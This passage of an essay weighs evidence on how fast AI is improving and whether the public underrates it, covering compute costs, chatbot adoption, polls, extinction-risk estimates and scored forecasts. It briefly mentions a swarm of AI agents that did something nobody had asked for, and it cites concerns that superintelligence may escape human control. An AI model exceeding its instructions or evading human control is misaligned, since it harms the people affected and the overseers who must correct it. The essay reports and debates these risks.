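If the loss of a company's models began to fall faster instead, that would suggest the company had increased compute more steeply than before, found better methods or data, or done both. It would not show that the models' abilities were improving at the same rate, because the same drop in loss can bring a large gain on one task and almost none on another.

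Money may limit progress before the mathematics does. Suppose companies quadruple the compute in their largest training runs every year while the price of a calculation falls by 30%. The cost of the largest run then grows 2.8-fold a year, so a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $170 billion in five years. Prego (2026) reported in *Estados Unidos tendrá que gastar un mínimo del 9% de su PIB* that the United States would have to spend at least 9% of its GDP on AI for current investment to make sense. If customers don't spend that much, investors may stop paying for larger runs even while the models keep improving. Chips and electricity also add delays, because factories and power stations take years to build.

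Todd built this limit into his forecast. He argued that progress will slow if AI can't do AI research by 2030, but will continue or even accelerate if it can. Better methods could then make up for slower growth in computing. METR's trend can continue to 2027 only if companies keep up their present spending for another year or so. Whether it continues into the 2030s also depends on how much of the research AI can take over.

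## Whether the public underestimates the pace

Trend lines like these often come with the claim that AI is advancing faster than the public perceives. In *¿Y tú? ¿Cómo piensas?*, a column for *El Español*, Enrique Dans (2025) wrote that most people believe AI is already finished and treat ChatGPT as a kind of end point, but that today's models are only a rough first version of what is coming.

Llaneras starts from what AI can already do. In the August 2026 article, Llaneras and colleagues wrote that AI had transformed the world in four years and that its impact on the economy and everyday life was already clear. In his September column, Llaneras added that it is now hard not to believe the technology is powerful. A reader could accept both statements and still badly misjudge how fast AI is improving.

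As with METR's time horizons, an error about the growth rate matters more the further ahead people look, while someone who underrates today's systems by half stays only one doubling behind. The two mistakes are also connected. A person who tried a free chatbot in 2023, found it unreliable and never went back has a wrong idea of today's AI because it has improved so much since.

### How quickly people took up chatbots

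The August article's adoption chart shows how long four technologies took to reach half of Americans. Personal computers took more than a decade, the internet six years, smartphones five, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini just over two. Llaneras and colleagues conclude that generative AI is probably the fastest-adopted mass technology in history. For Spain, they cite a figure from the national telecommunications observatory, ONTSI: 55% of internet users say they use generative AI tools. If about 95% of people in Spain are online, that is roughly 52% of the population.

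The comparison depends partly on the starting dates. The internet's six years presumably begin in the mid-1990s, when web browsers brought it to the public, since counting from the network's start in 1983 would give more than 15. The later date is reasonable because hardly any household could go online in 1983, but the exact gap is debatable. Chatbots have a much clearer starting point, ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

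The journalists themselves give a reason not to read too much into the speed. People once had to install a modem to get online and go to a shop to get a mobile phone, whereas a chatbot is software they can start using with one click. The journalists expect many later technologies to spread just as quickly. If they are right, AI set the record in good part because people already had phones and connections, and less because of anything special about AI.

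Adoption figures count people regardless of how they use the tool, so they don't measure capability. Someone who asks for one recipe a month counts as much as a programmer who hands over a day's work every morning. The curve can rise without any improvement in the models if a company makes its product free or a phone maker preinstalls it. Adoption also has a ceiling, as an exam score does.

Business spending is a somewhat better sign of usefulness, because a company that gets nothing from a subscription will probably cancel it. The article cites Ramp, which processes payments for tens of thousands of American companies. More than half of the businesses in its data pay at least one AI provider, and 43% pay for Anthropic's Claude. But Ramp's customers may be keener on new software than the average firm, and these figures count a company with five subscriptions the same as one that has reorganised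 its work around AI.

These figures matter to the argument about perception mainly because they show how many people have tried a chatbot. Those people have seen it draft a letter or explain a tax form, so they should have a fair idea of what ordinary products can do. They are much less likely to notice how fast AI is improving. Most use one product, often the free version, for much the same tasks from month to month, and a new model that has learned to prove theorems may be no better at those tasks than the one before it.

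### "More power and more fear"

In 2024, Llaneras mapped the opinions of experts and commentators on two axes, one for how far AI would advance and one for whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. He placed himself among the moderate optimists. He recalls finding people in every quadrant, including one he calls inconsistent because the people in it thought AI was nothing special and also extremely dangerous. By September 2026, he wrote, the consensus had shifted towards "more power and more fear".

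The shift towards power is consistent with many commentators having underestimated AI in 2024. But the map sketched informed opinion, so it can't show what the wider public thought then or thinks now.

His clearest example of the shift is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon left that month and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. Hours later Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI act as its developers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. Many commentators treated his post as a blunder or as marketing ahead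 of Anthropic's stock market launch. Axios pointed out that prominent figures had given similar estimates for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. In September these estimates reached many people who had never heard them.

Llaneras collects other estimates to see whether 10% is unusual. In the largest survey of AI researchers, which uses data from 2024, half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct or permanently take control away from it. Yann LeCun, who shared Spain's Princess of Asturias Award with Hinton and two other AI pioneers, thinks the risk is smaller than that of an asteroid. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform of the kind Llaneras has praised, give a 0.6% chance that AI will wipe out all or nearly all of humanity before 2100.

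These estimates cover different events and periods, so they are hard to compare directly. Spread evenly over time, Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year. The Metaculus figure is about 0.008% a year, more than a hundred times lower.

Llaneras thinks the exact probability of extinction matters less than accepting that AI is powerful, because every very powerful technology carries risks. Some of those risks are mundane, such as the effect of chatbots on children's education, and an extinction probability does not help assess them.

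This is persuasive as a reason to pay attention, since even a 0.6% chance of extinction would justify serious precautions, but less so when people have to decide how much to give up. A government considering a ten-year halt to AI development would have to weigh the risk against the medicines and economic growth the halt would delay. It could sensibly decide differently if the risk were 1% a year than if it were 0.008%.

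He is also too quick to call one quadrant inconsistent. In *Are we all going to die or is it just theatrics?*, Pascual (2026) reports on experts who think people are exaggerating what AI can do. They accuse the industry of using fear of extinction to hide harm that is already happening, including mental health problems among some users, strain on education and work, data centres' use of water and energy, and autonomous weapons. A fairly crude system can do such damage if enough people depend on it or somebody arms it, so someone can consistently think AI is both overrated and dangerous. If these experts are right, the public's main mistake about present AI is to overestimate it.

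By contrast, Julio Gonzalo, one of the UNED researchers who studied memorised exam answers, calls the idea of AI imminently and deliberately annihilating humanity "delusional" in *The AI apocalypse has already begun* (2026). He argues that AI has no will of its own. It follows instructions and is free only to find ways of carrying them out with the tools it has, which may include internet access or a user's digital certificate for the tax office. But he thinks the chance that generative AI will cause serious harm is high and growing.

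Gonzalo and Llaneras disagree less than their headlines suggest. Llaneras's column begins with a swarm of AI agents that did something nobody had asked for. Gonzalo's account allows for that, because a system that searches for ways to carry out an instruction can find a harmful one. The lack of a will also doesn't limit how fast AI improves. Gonzalo argues more strongly that panic over losing control of AI distracts people from school results and from human responsibility for what AI does.

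He also writes in his article that friends sent him many questions on WhatsApp. Some asked whether to take out a mortgage or spend their savings while they waited for extinction. These friends clearly didn't think AI had stopped developing, but an expert's friends aren't a representative sample of the public.

### Surveys and scored forecasts

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) comes closest to testing both claims at once. The company polled its staff and American adults in August and found that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. This is fairly good evidence that the public does not underrate present AI. Anthropic's employees work with the newest models every day, so if the public were far behind, the two groups' answers should have differed widely. Both groups could still be wrong in the same direction, and the poll did not cover Llaneras's Spanish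 readers.

Among the Anthropic staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The gap alone can't show who is right. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and the company gains if others come to share their view. But events soon after the poll supported the staff's prediction. In early September, one of OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famously hard problems in mathematics, amid accusations of plagiarism that Pascual also mentions. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but the discovery was of comparable stature and came more than three years before 2030.

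The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), but it doesn't settle whether people notice the pace, because "too fast" combines an estimate of speed with a preference about it. Someone who thinks AI is advancing slowly might choose that answer because they want it to stop, and someone who is delighted by rapid progress would not choose it. The poll does count against the simple version of the argument that Dans put forward in 2025, at least for Americans a year later, because people who believed AI had stopped developing would be unlikely to say it was developing too fast.

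A better test is to compare people's forecasts with what happens. Llaneras told Arias that he puts numbers on his own predictions partly so that readers can compare their expectations with his. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts against what had happened. The public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

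Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

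This is the best available support for the claim that the public underestimates the pace, because it compares people's expectations with outcomes rather than with other people's expectations. Ordinary people made much the same mistake as some of the world's best forecasters, so ignorance of AI can't be the whole explanation. More likely, people of all kinds find rapid exponential growth hard to extrapolate, or distrust the result when they do.

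Eighteen months is a short record, though, and the misses aren't independent. One unexpected advance in training could raise mathematics scores, programming ability and revenue together, so a dozen wrong forecasts may reflect only one or two surprises. People who underestimated the pace in 2025 may also have corrected their forecasts since then, or overcorrected them.

### Fast models in slow organisations

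People who follow AI benchmarks closely may still see little change at work. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which include much office work.

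The way organisations work can limit how much people gain from faster AI. For example, a permit for a new factory might take 100 days, 20 for preparing the documents and 80 for inspections and approvals. If AI prepares the documents ten times faster, the permit takes 82 days. If a later model is ten times faster again, it takes 80.2. The second improvement is as large as the first on a chart of AI speed, but it saves the applicant less than two days. To shorten the wait much further, the authority would have to change how it inspects and approves factories.

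A person who says that AI is changing life slowly may therefore be right about its effects but wrong about how fast the models are improving. A survey can't separate these two judgements if its only question is whether AI is "moving fast". The argument that effects lag behind the models is weaker for harmful uses, because attackers don't need an institution's approval to change how they work. According to Pascual, Anthropic announced in September that it had halted possible attempts to develop chemical weapons with its models. Some dangers could arrive almost as fast as the models improve, while many of the benefits depend on hospitals, schools and public offices reorganising first.
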